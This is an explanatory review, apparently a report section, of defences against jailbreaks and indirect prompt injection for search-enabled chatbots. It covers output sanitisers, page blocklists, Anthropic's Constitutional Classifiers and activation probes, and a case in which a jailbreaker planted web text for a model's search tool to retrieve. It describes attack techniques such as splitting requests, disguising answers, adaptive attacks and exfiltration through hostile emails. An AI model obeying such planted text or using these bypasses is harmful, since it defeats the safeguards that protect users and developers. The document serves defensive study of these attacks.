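The closest test of this idea concerns indirect prompt injection. Shi and colleagues used a classifier that compares the model's tool call with the user's instructions, without reading any retrieved text. If the user asks the model to summarise an email and it tries to send an email instead, the classifier can flag the mismatch. It was the strongest defence they tested, even against attacks designed to get around it. It is weaker when the attacker's goal resembles the user's.

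In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so the search query will match what the user asked for. The check therefore has to determine whether the query's subject is dangerous, often from only a few words. Reading the query together with the original message should help, because a plain query about a dangerous subject is more suspicious when the original message was unreadable. Training can also discourage unsafe queries, as SafeSearch does by rewarding safe ones.

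A query check won't catch every disguised request. Splitting a request into harmless parts may produce only harmless queries. A model can also answer from what it learned in training, which leaves no query to check. Zhan and colleagues' models usually did this when they had no search tool.

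## Filtering what the search tool returns

If a disguised request gets past the input filter and the search query looks harmless too, a developer can still check what comes back. Developers often call this "sanitising" the tool output, but the word covers three different jobs:

- Removing instructions deletes text that tries to give the model orders. It protects the user from an indirect prompt injection.
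- Blocking withholds a whole page or website, because its content is harmful or because its owner is trying to cheat visitors.
- Reducing passes on only the parts of a page that the task needs, so that less unwanted text of any kind reaches the model.

Most published work on filtering search results is about removing malicious instructions from web pages. It assumes the user is honest, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and the pages may contain no such instructions.

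### Removing hidden instructions

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a simple sanitiser. A second language model reads each tool output together with the user's task, deletes anything that looks like a planted instruction, and passes the rest to the main model. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks, the sanitiser cut the success rate of planted instructions against GPT-4o from 57.7 percent to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 74.1 percent of its tasks with the sanitiser and 83.0 percent without it, though each figure is uncertain by more than five points.

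Bhagwatkar and colleagues treat the perfect score partly as a sign that the attacks in public test sets are too weak. They also found bugs and misleading success measures in several of those sets.

A fixed set of attacks can only show that a defence stops those attacks, so several evaluations from 2026 let the attacker adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average success rate across defences was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. Some defences that did well against fixed attacks, including a detector and a specially trained model, let through as many as 50 percent of adaptive ones. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, chosen for being vulnerable, so the rates would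 probably be lower over the full test set.

*MINE* (2026) describes a filter that deletes suspect passages and reports a test by an attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings. The attacker succeeded 4.8 percent of the time on one set of documents and 23.2 percent on a long-context version of it. Search results tend to be long, so the higher figure is probably the better guide for a search tool. The model's accuracy also fell from 85.5 percent to 65.1 percent on the long version. Two rival defences kept successful attacks rare only by throwing away the text the model needed, so it answered fewer than 10 percent of the questions correctly on the shorter version.

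*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences, including several that strip suspect text. Defences that worked on one kind of task often failed on another, and an attack that adjusted to each defence's responses got past many of them. Many defences also failed when the attacker's goal resembled the user's own task. For example, if a user asks a question and the page gives a false answer, the page contains disinformation but no foreign instruction to remove.

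In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) built 90 tasks in which an outsider plants text to change a decision they have no authority to make, such as the size of a payment. Some of the text pushes the agent towards a goal, while the rest misstates the facts or the meaning of a record. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded, averaged over five models, with and without a tool that detects and removes planted text.

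| What the planted text tried to change | No defence (%) | With removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| The expected consequences | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| The available options | 19.0 | 3.9 |
| The meaning of the data | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| The current facts | 18.6 | 12.1 |

On the two models the researchers examined closely, the tool completely removed 78 to 85 percent of the texts aimed at the goal, but only 26 to 34 percent of those that misstated the facts or the meaning of the data. The gap remained after the researchers rewrote the attacks to avoid detection. However, they optimised the rewrites against a different detector, so an attacker with access to the tool might do better.

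The tool interfered little with normal work. It deleted legitimate text in at most 4.8 percent of the closely examined runs, and the agents completed 98.0 percent of their tasks when nobody attacked. A stricter system, which tracks where each piece of data came from, reduced successful attacks to 1.3 percent, but agents using it completed only 13.3 percent of their tasks.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues suggest that filters should also check whether a source has the authority to settle the decision. This suits a company whose own records outrank a customer's email. It is harder to apply to a web search, where usually nobody has named an authoritative source in advance.

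None of this helps when a page's ordinary content is the problem. The AgentREVEAL pages, for example, had no hidden instructions to remove, though Nawal and colleagues didn't test an instruction remover on them. A sanitiser like the one Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested is also designed to preserve whatever the user's task needs, on the assumption that the task is legitimate. If the task is harmful, the sanitiser may preserve exactly the material the developer wants to keep out.

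### Blocking harmful pages

A page filter checks the content itself. Nawal and colleagues ran Meta's Llama Guard 3 on 1,498 pages, without including the requests that had led to them. It flagged 39.4 percent of the pages that provided everything a harmful request asked for and 18.8 percent of the pages that opposed the request. It let through about three quarters of all the pages.

The filter can partly distinguish enabling pages from opposing ones, since it flagged the former about twice as often. But it would have to catch nearly all the enabling pages to be much use, because one can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues found that a single Wikipedia document caused most of the drop in Llama 3.2's refusals. If a search returns five fully enabling pages and the filter judges each independently, the chance that it blocks all five is 0.394⁵, or about 1 percent.

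A better classifier would help only up to a point. Many pages are harmless to most readers but useful to a few with bad intentions, and nothing on the page shows which kind of reader is reading it. Even a perfect filter for harmful pages would let through opposing pages, which also made answers more harmful in AgentREVEAL.

The filter's verdict also depends on how the page is presented to it. In a later test on 577 pairs of requests and pages, the same classifier judged each page alone and flagged 37.0 percent of the opposing pages and 53.7 percent of the enabling ones. These rates seem to differ from the earlier ones mostly because the researchers presented the text differently.

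### Blocklists and limits on web addresses

A source blocklist avoids judging every page by judging each website once. OpenAI's system card for deep research matches each risk with its safeguards:

| Risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Safety training; no building of or visits to arbitrary web addresses |
| Forbidden content | Safety training; blocklist; output classifiers; output filters; monitoring for abuse |
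| Exposure of personal data | Safety training; blocklist; monitoring for abuse |

OpenAI therefore treats two of the jobs separately. It doesn't list the blocklist as a defence against planted instructions, or the limit on web addresses as a defence against forbidden content.

The card gives no separate result for the blocklist. On 55 hand-written tests about personal data, the finished product scored 0.96 out of 1 for following OpenAI's policy, compared with 0.69 for a version OpenAI calls "rails free". On 200 generated tests, the scores were 0.98 and 0.78. The improvement could come from the training, the blocklist or both.

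The card also describes a use of site blocking that shows how hard it is to make a blocklist complete. OpenAI has been working on blocking sites that hold the answers to its tests, so that the model can't look them up. But in hacking exercises, a model might come across a partial solution or the source code without searching for the answer, so OpenAI is also writing tests whose answers have never been online. A developer who wants to keep forbidden material away from a model can't do the same, because the material is already on the web.

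The limit on web addresses protects a user's secrets even after a planted instruction has worked. OpenAI also trained the model to resist such instructions. In its text-only tests, between 1.5 and 4.0 percent of attacks worked before these measures and at most 0.5 percent afterwards. With images, the highest success rate fell from 18.5 percent to 2.6 percent (one attack in 38).

OpenAI correctly expected some real attacks to be more advanced than its tests. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, later reported that researchers had used a hostile email to get personal data out of deep research through its Gmail connection. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Embrace The Red's commentary on OpenAI's later work on address checks, notes that the checks target data leaks and that OpenAI doesn't claim they stop indirect prompt injection.

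### Warning users about malicious sites

A search result can also harm an honest user even if it contains no instructions for the model, for example by sending the user to a fake login page. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025, first released as *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*) reports this problem in all seven AI search engines tested, including ChatGPT Search and Perplexity.

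One defence works on the finished answer and its links, so it acts one step later than a filter on tool output. GPT-4.1 first checks the answer for six kinds of risk, including phishing, malware and scams, and adds warnings or safer alternatives. A detector then checks each link. Finally, an agent combines the results into a new answer that lists the safe links.

Luo and colleagues tried the defence on 46 risky answers with three link detectors. They also tested each detector on 83 malicious and 121 harmless links.

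| Link detector | Risky answers given a warning (of 46) | Malicious links caught (of 83) | Harmless links flagged (of 121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the GPT-4.1 check | 17 | – | – |
| PhishLLM, an existing phishing detector | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 reading the address and page code | 36 | 67 | 13 |
| A small classifier using 15 features of the link | 46 | 83 | 83 |

The small classifier caught every risky answer, but this is less impressive because it also flagged more than two thirds of the harmless links. PhishLLM did badly partly because about half of the malicious sites weren't phishing sites.

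According to the paper's abstract, the defence loses about 10.7 percent of the available information. This matches the 13 of 121 harmless links that the GPT-4.1 detector flagged, so the figure applies to the version that warned about only 36 of the 46 risky answers. The first release of the paper reported a much higher loss, with 34.4 percent of harmless addresses flagged.

In these tests, a defence succeeds if the answer includes a warning. The warning helps someone looking for a company's official website, but it doesn't stop someone seeking forbidden material from receiving it.

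The underlying problem persists. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes research, published in June, in which the security company asked four leading answer engines nearly 3,000 questions about brands' web pages. The engines returned links to live sites that attackers controlled, some more often than others. Netcraft has a commercial interest in the problem, but its results fit those of Luo and colleagues.

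### Reducing a page to what the task needs

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, keep planted instructions out by giving the agent only the data it needs, such as one email address instead of a whole contact record. Before the agent uses a tool, a language model specifies what data the result should contain, what format the data should have and what values would make sense. When the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits and discards the rest. This usually removes planted instructions, because they rarely look like a date or an email address.

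This method doesn't suit tasks that need long passages, such as summarising an email. For these, Yu, Cheng and Liu add a check that shows the text to a model and monitors whether it tries to use a tool. If it does, the model removes the words that triggered the attempt. With both the method and the check in place, fewer than 1 percent of attacks worked on three open models, while the agents' success at ordinary tasks under attack was moderate. The researchers tested only three standard, fixed attacks, so an attacker who knew the method might succeed more often.

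A chatbot that answers questions from the web mostly needs long passages, so it would depend heavily on the second check. That check looks for text that makes a model use a tool, and would miss a page that only changes the model's answer.

Shortening a page could also, in principle, remove its harmful parts. Nawal and colleagues tested two common methods on six open models. In one, GPT-4o replaced each page with a 400-word summary. In the other, software cut the page into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens and kept the five that best matched the words of the harmful request.

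| What the model received | Harm score above baseline | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No page (baseline) | 0 | 22.2 |
| Full page | 0.92 | 46.9 |
| Summary | 0.58 | 38.9 |
| Five selected passages | 0.88 | 45.4 |

Selecting passages hardly helped, most likely because the software kept the passages closest to the harmful request and so discarded the least dangerous parts of the page. A chatbot whose search tool selects text for relevance, as the newer versions of Anthropic's do, may have the same problem.

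Summaries helped more. They brought Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate slightly below its baseline and lowered Qwen2.5-14B's from 58.3 to 38.7 percent, but barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's. A faithful summary drops details but keeps the topic, so summaries should have helped more if the harm came mainly from details on the page. This fits the other evidence that a page's topic is enough to weaken refusals in some models. GPT-4o wrote the summaries without instructions to make them safer, so a summariser that leaves out dangerous details might do better.

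### Reading the page together with the request

A page that is harmless to one reader may be dangerous to another, so the next step is to show the filter both the request and the page. Nawal and colleagues did this with the 577 pairs, about half with opposing pages and half with enabling ones. They also replaced each harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the page. The table shows how often Llama Guard 3 flagged each combination.

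| Request and page | Request alone (%) | Page alone (%) | Both together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, opposing page | 96.8 | 37.0 | 83.3 |
| Harmful request, enabling page | 97.3 | 53.7 | 88.9 |
| Harmful request, all pages | 97.1 | 45.6 | 86.1 |
| Neutral request, opposing page | 0.0 | 37.0 | 27.4 |
| Neutral request, enabling page | 0.0 | 53.7 | 42.2 |
| Neutral request, all pages | 0.0 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
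| Trivia question with its source page | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The filter caught 86.1 percent of harmful pairs of request and page, and flagged none of the 488 harmless ones. Nearly all of the useful signal was in the request. The filter caught 97.1 percent when it read the request alone, so adding the page lowered the detection rate by about 11 points. A harmless-looking page seems to have made the filter less likely to flag a harmful request. When it had flagged the request but not the page, it flagged the pair only 78.2 percent of the time.

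This is a problem when requests are disguised, because a filter that can't interpret the request has to rely on the page. The neutral requests give a rough idea of how the filter performs then, but the overall figure of 35.0 percent makes it look worse than it is. That figure includes opposing pages, most of which the filter shouldn't flag because letting a model summarise a page of warnings is usually right. On enabling pages, where a summary could pass on something harmful, the rate still fell sharply, from 88.9 to 42.2 percent. This is lower than the 53.7 percent that the filter flagged when it saw only the page.

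A neutral request differs from a disguised one because the user really is asking only for a summary. A disguise might also trigger a filter for other reasons, such as odd characters, so the test is a better guide to fluent requests that hide their purpose than to requests containing such characters.

The finished answer is a stronger signal than the fetched page. When Llama Guard 3 checked each answer alongside the original request, the attack success rate fell from 46.4 to 5.1 percent for models that had fetched a page, and from 24.6 to 3.6 percent for models without one. However, its false-positive rate was 21 to 25 percent with fetched pages and 7 to 9 percent without. An answer based on a page about a dangerous subject probably looks more suspicious even when it gives the user no real help.

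Every request in the test was harmful, so these false positives don't show how often the filter would stop ordinary users. The filter also received those requests undisguised, which made its task easier.

### The cost to legitimate research

Doctors, journalists, security researchers and worried parents look up dangerous subjects for good reasons. A page filter is a problem for them because it can't take those reasons into account. Llama Guard 3 flagged 18.8 percent of opposing pages, which warn people about a danger or explain how to prevent it. At that rate, if a search returned ten such pages, the filter would withhold about two of them.

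Luo and colleagues argue that a small share of false alarms does limited damage because many good links remain. This is reasonable for popular subjects, but a specialised medical or technical question may have only two or three good pages.

The perfect record on trivia questions is weak evidence about how these users would fare. Even for trivia, zero false alarms in 488 pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent. More importantly, trivia questions are nothing like a toxicologist's question about a poison. A useful test would pair legitimate questions on sensitive subjects with the pages that answer them.

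OpenAI has tested something closer to this, though it measured refusals rather than pages lost to filtering. On harmless requests that touch on dangerous subjects, deep research scored 0.86 for avoiding unnecessary refusals, compared with 0.79 for o1 and 0.71 for GPT-4o. A search product with a blocklist can therefore refuse fewer harmless requests than older models, but a score of 0.86 means it still refused a fair number of them.

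Removing instructions from a page usually withholds less from the user than blocking the whole page, because the rest of the text gets through. It could still frustrate someone studying prompt injection, since an article on the subject may quote the text that the filter deletes.

Filters that delete text silently also leave the user unable to tell a blocked source from one that doesn't exist. Telling the user that something is missing would help an honest researcher look elsewhere, but it would also show an attacker that the filter had reacted. Geng and colleagues built their adaptive attack on that kind of feedback. For scams and malware, the user is the one at risk, so a visible warning makes sense. For material that the user isn't supposed to have, the developer has to weigh the researcher's need to know that something was removed against the help a warning gives an attacker.

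## Judging the request and the answer together

In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 prevented most harmful answers by checking each one alongside the original request, even though it is a general-purpose filter. Anthropic's researchers have published two detailed papers on the filters the company built to guard Claude. The first system checked requests and answers separately. Testers found ways to make a forbidden request and its answer each look harmless on its own, so the successor, a year later, checks them together.

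### Training filters from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what a model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the list allows high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the filters block too many harmless requests.

A language model trained only to be helpful writes requests that cover every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers then have models translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the filters learn to recognise a subject however someone words it. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add harmless text from contractors. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list of categories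 and generate new data.

Two classifiers learn from this data. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads only the answer and, after each token, estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The output classifier has to judge the answer before it is finished because the system can't take back words the user has already seen.

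Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most questions in a subject. They invited people to attack a prototype with ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it in total. None of the 113 jailbreaks they reported got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also blocked about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it useless as a product.

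A later version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, was much more practical. In an automated test, it stopped over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It required 23.7 percent more computation and blocked an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations, a rough figure because it represents about 19 conversations out of 5,000.

In another test, on a sample of prompts from the first round of attacks, 14 percent succeeded when the model had only its own safety training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 percent.

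Anthropic then opened a system of this kind to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### The gap between two separate checks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed. The first is a request split into pieces that are scattered through a longer, harmless text. The input classifier can miss the request because it isn't in one place. The second is a disguised answer, which the user gets the model to write in a form that hides the subject. The output classifier can miss this because it hasn't read the message that explains the disguise.

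Neither weakness lets an attacker past the filters every time. Sharma and colleagues had already trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, and a filter can recognise many disguised answers without access to the request. But an attacker who combines the two methods needs only one version of the attack to get past both filters.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four answer options each. It normally got 74.2 percent right. Under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer, it got 32.3 and 49 percent. Guessing would get 25 percent, so the first attack removed about 85 percent of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

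Because two attacks of the same general kind differed so much in cost, the researchers expect attackers to find others that cost less. Their test also leaves out the disguises that are hardest to detect, which make sense only to someone who has read the request.

Anthropic relies partly on this loss of ability in its risk report of February 2026. It expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbroken model that often gets things wrong would be a poor guide, especially for someone who can't tell which answers are wrong. Anthropic says it has done limited testing of this.

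The argument is weaker when the user wants a single fact. It may also be weaker for a model with search, because copying a fact from a web page takes less ability than working out the answer to a GPQA question.

### Reading the answer as the model writes it

The successor replaces the two filters with one exchange classifier. It first checks the request alone, as the input classifier did. While the model writes, the classifier checks the answer together with the request, a few tokens at a time, and can stop the answer at any point. This helps with split requests, because the model often puts the pieces together in its answer, and with disguised answers, because the classifier can read the message that set up the disguise.

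The exchange classifier needed no special training. Cunningham and colleagues took the kind of classifier they had used for requests and ran it on the answers too. It was larger than the old output classifier, so the new system used 50 percent more compute.

To compare the systems, testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers counted a serious failure when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of answers from a model without safeguards. The older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000.

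The exchange classifier's rate of serious failures is less than half the older system's, but two failures are too few to be sure the difference is real. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four serious failures on average, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers think this had little effect.

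The exchange classifier also had fewer of the most severe failures. Four attacks on the older system obtained answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

### Passing suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10 percent of traffic, to a larger classifier. The small one can be overcautious because its false alarms lead only to a second check. It costs about a third as much per exchange as the larger one, so the cost relative to running the larger one on everything is:

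0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

With newer models and other engineering improvements, the two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. It had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as the single classifier.

No attack in the bounty programme, which paid testers for successful jailbreaks, got similarly detailed answers to all eight questions. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty results therefore underestimate what the most capable attackers can do.

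### Probing the model's activations

Even the small classifier has to read every exchange, and it accounted for about 77 percent of the two-stage system's cost. Cunningham and colleagues found a cheaper first stage in the model they were guarding. As a language model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

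z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The a's are the activations at the current token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A score z of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, −3 gives about 5 percent, and 5 gives more than 99 percent.

The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work. The paper estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. Earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that probes performed about as well as a classifier 2 percent of the size of the guarded model.

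A probe gives a new score at every token, so a single high score could block a harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens in training and use a running average afterwards. Suppose fifteen tokens score −3 and the next scores 5. Judged by its own score, the last token would almost certainly be harmful. The average score is (15 × −3 + 5) ÷ 16 = −2.5, which gives a probability of harm of about 8 percent.

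Training has a further difficulty, because each example has one label for the whole exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. Standard training would push the probe towards 50 percent on the shared opening. To avoid this, the researchers give each token a weight in training that depends on its averaged score:

weight of token t = exp(zₜ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_T)]

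Here T is the number of tokens. A token with a score of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the harmless opening has almost no effect. A harmless token that wrongly gets a high score also has a large effect.

The attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4 percent on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, nearly as low as the larger classifier's. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, and none of the recorded attacks had been designed to fool a probe.

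### The complete system

The final version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier. The system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work. They found no attack that made it answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The table compares the four systems.

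| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Live traffic blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

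Together, the three newer systems had eight serious failures in about 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence for reading the whole exchange than the results from any one system. The evidence is still imperfect because the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards partway through. One failure is also too few to show that the final version is safer than the two before it.

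The cost saving is much clearer. The final version costs about 40 times less than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the older system. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The same article describes the 0.05 percent flag rate as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. That comparison overstates how well the new design avoids false alarms. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older system for their comparison, it blocked only 0.073 percent of traffic, and both intermediate versions blocked less than the final one. Most of the drop probably comes from other changes, such as better training data and different thresholds.

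A rate of 0.05 percent is low for a filter that covers every conversation, but it still means 500 flags per million requests. If 100 of the million requests were attacks and the system caught them all, one flag in five would be correct.

### Later attacks and wider monitoring

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports the first automated attack known to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attack also beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both companies have since added countermeasures. The institute thinks better classifiers may not be enough, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

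In November, Anthropic announced an automated tester called Anvil. It found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biology tests and equally severe ones in the other, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Automated attackers may find failures that people miss, so the 1,736 hours of testing are less reassuring than they were in January.

Anthropic's February risk report says the company had put less emphasis on reviewing conversations afterwards because the results hadn't been useful enough to act on. The company has since expanded this work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude judges the safety of the conversation after each of its responses. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the text.

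On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These percentages don't count any misuse that the stronger classifier missed. A disguise that got the model to answer might also affect its judgement of the conversation, although by then it can read its own answer. Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't found.

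A check on one exchange can still miss a project that someone spreads over many requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that Anthropic has begun a public test of monitoring for such projects. The monitoring is for business customers who don't let Anthropic keep their conversations, and the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

### What the classifiers don't cover

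The rules in both papers cover only weapons of mass destruction. A classifier trained on these rules isn't designed to stop a model from giving out a private person's address or writing misinformation. Protection can be uneven as a result. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the AI Security Institute needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, but only ten minutes to get other harmful content.

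Anthropic has since added classifiers for cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate requests are harder to separate. A security professional and a criminal may ask for the same thing, and the difference is whether they have permission. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin", so the classifiers block many requests that the company would prefer to allow. Adding a new subject to the rules is easy, but false alarms about cybersecurity may do more harm than false alarms about nuclear weapons, because few people ask about nuclear weapons for work.

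Some traffic doesn't pass through the classifiers. In February 2026, Anthropic used them on its more capable models but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, which it considered less dangerous. It also exempted some vetted users, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company.

Other gaps were mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging. Anthropic later had a model review the human messages, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate testing.

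In the original red-team test, a smaller bug let some testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues also found bugs that worked as jailbreaks and recommend testing the whole system as well as the classifier.

### Models that search the web

Neither paper reports a test with a search tool. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot on preset questions and say that other settings remain an open question. Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss search, so it is uncertain how well their system would work with web pages in the context.

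An exchange classifier judges what the answer says, so it can block a harmful fact whether the model learned it in training or copied it from a web page. It could also read the model's search queries.

However, web pages could make false alarms more common, as they did for Llama Guard. A probe might have the same problem, because the page changes the activations the probe reads. A page of safety advice about a poison could raise its score even if the answer contains only that advice.

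The effect of length is also unknown. In the tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues cut off the exchanges at 20,000 tokens, and a research task with many searches could easily exceed that limit.

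## Why several safeguards must fail together

In early 2025, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator reported getting Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max model to output obscene rap lyrics. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Pliny had put text on the web months earlier, and a message to the newly released model led its search tool to that text. Other people then claimed the same result with other models.

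The evidence is thin because it comes mostly from Pliny and includes neither a success rate nor a test of the same message with search turned off. The output was fairly harmless, since anyone can look up the lyrics. But the case shows how many things have to go right for an attacker who relies on search.

### Four conditions for the Qwen attack

| What had to happen | What could have prevented it |
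|---|---|
| The search engine indexed Pliny's pages | A blocklist, or a list of the only sites allowed |
| The model searched and found those pages | A check on the search query |
| The model trusted the text on the pages | Training to ignore instructions in tool output, or a filter that removes them |
| The answer reached the user unchecked | An output filter or an exchange classifier |

The attack needed all four conditions, so any one of these safeguards could have stopped it, though some were more likely to than others. Blocking GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted the pages, would have made the chatbot much less useful to programmers. Blocking only Pliny's pages would have required someone to notice them first. A query check would have had little to flag if the query looked harmless.

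Models have become much better at resisting hostile instructions in the material they retrieve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test that places such instructions in the output of search and other tools. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.423 out of 1 for resisting them, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. The test uses known attacks, so models may do worse against new ones.

An output filter probably had the best chance of stopping the Qwen attack, because it can recognise obscene lyrics without any information about how the user got them. But the filter has to cover the subject, and the classifiers in Anthropic's two papers check for help with weapons of mass destruction, not obscene lyrics.

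### Jailbreak, injection or poisoning

Some observers described the attack as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the material a model learns from. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told The Stack that he would instead call it an indirect prompt injection, because the model got the text through search. He said it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same pages in training.

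The case fits more than one label because Pliny wrote both the message and the pages. The message makes it a jailbreak, and the pages make it look like an indirect prompt injection. The timing makes it even harder to label, because the pages had been online for months when Alibaba released the model, so Alibaba could have collected them as training data.

Sending the same message with search turned off would help show whether the model needed the search tool to produce the lyrics. It is also unclear what the pages contributed. Simonovich says the search brought in the lyrics, while Pliny describes planting "custom protocols", which sounds more like instructions. If the pages held only instructions, the lyrics may have come from the model's training.

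The label matters because it affects which safeguard a developer chooses. Removing Pliny's pages from the training data would not stop a model from finding them through search. Kevin Breen of the security company Immersive Labs thinks attackers will find it much easier to plant text in outside sources than in a large company's training data.

Simonovich was more worried about honest users, such as a programmer whose chatbot recommends a malicious software package that someone has planted online. That recommendation would be harder for an output filter to catch than obscene lyrics, because a malicious package can look like a legitimate one.

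### Multiplying the chances

An attack that has to get past four checks succeeds only if it passes all of them on the same attempt:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that an attack passes the first check. Each later p is the chance that it passes the corresponding check, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

As an illustration, suppose that each of four checks misses 20 percent of attacks. If the checks are independent, an attack that passes one is no more likely than any other attack to pass the next, and 0.16 percent get through all four. Now suppose that the last three checks each miss 70 percent of the attacks that reach them:

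| Attacks remaining after | Independent checks (%) | Correlated checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Check 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Check 3 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Check 4 | 0.16 | 6.9 |

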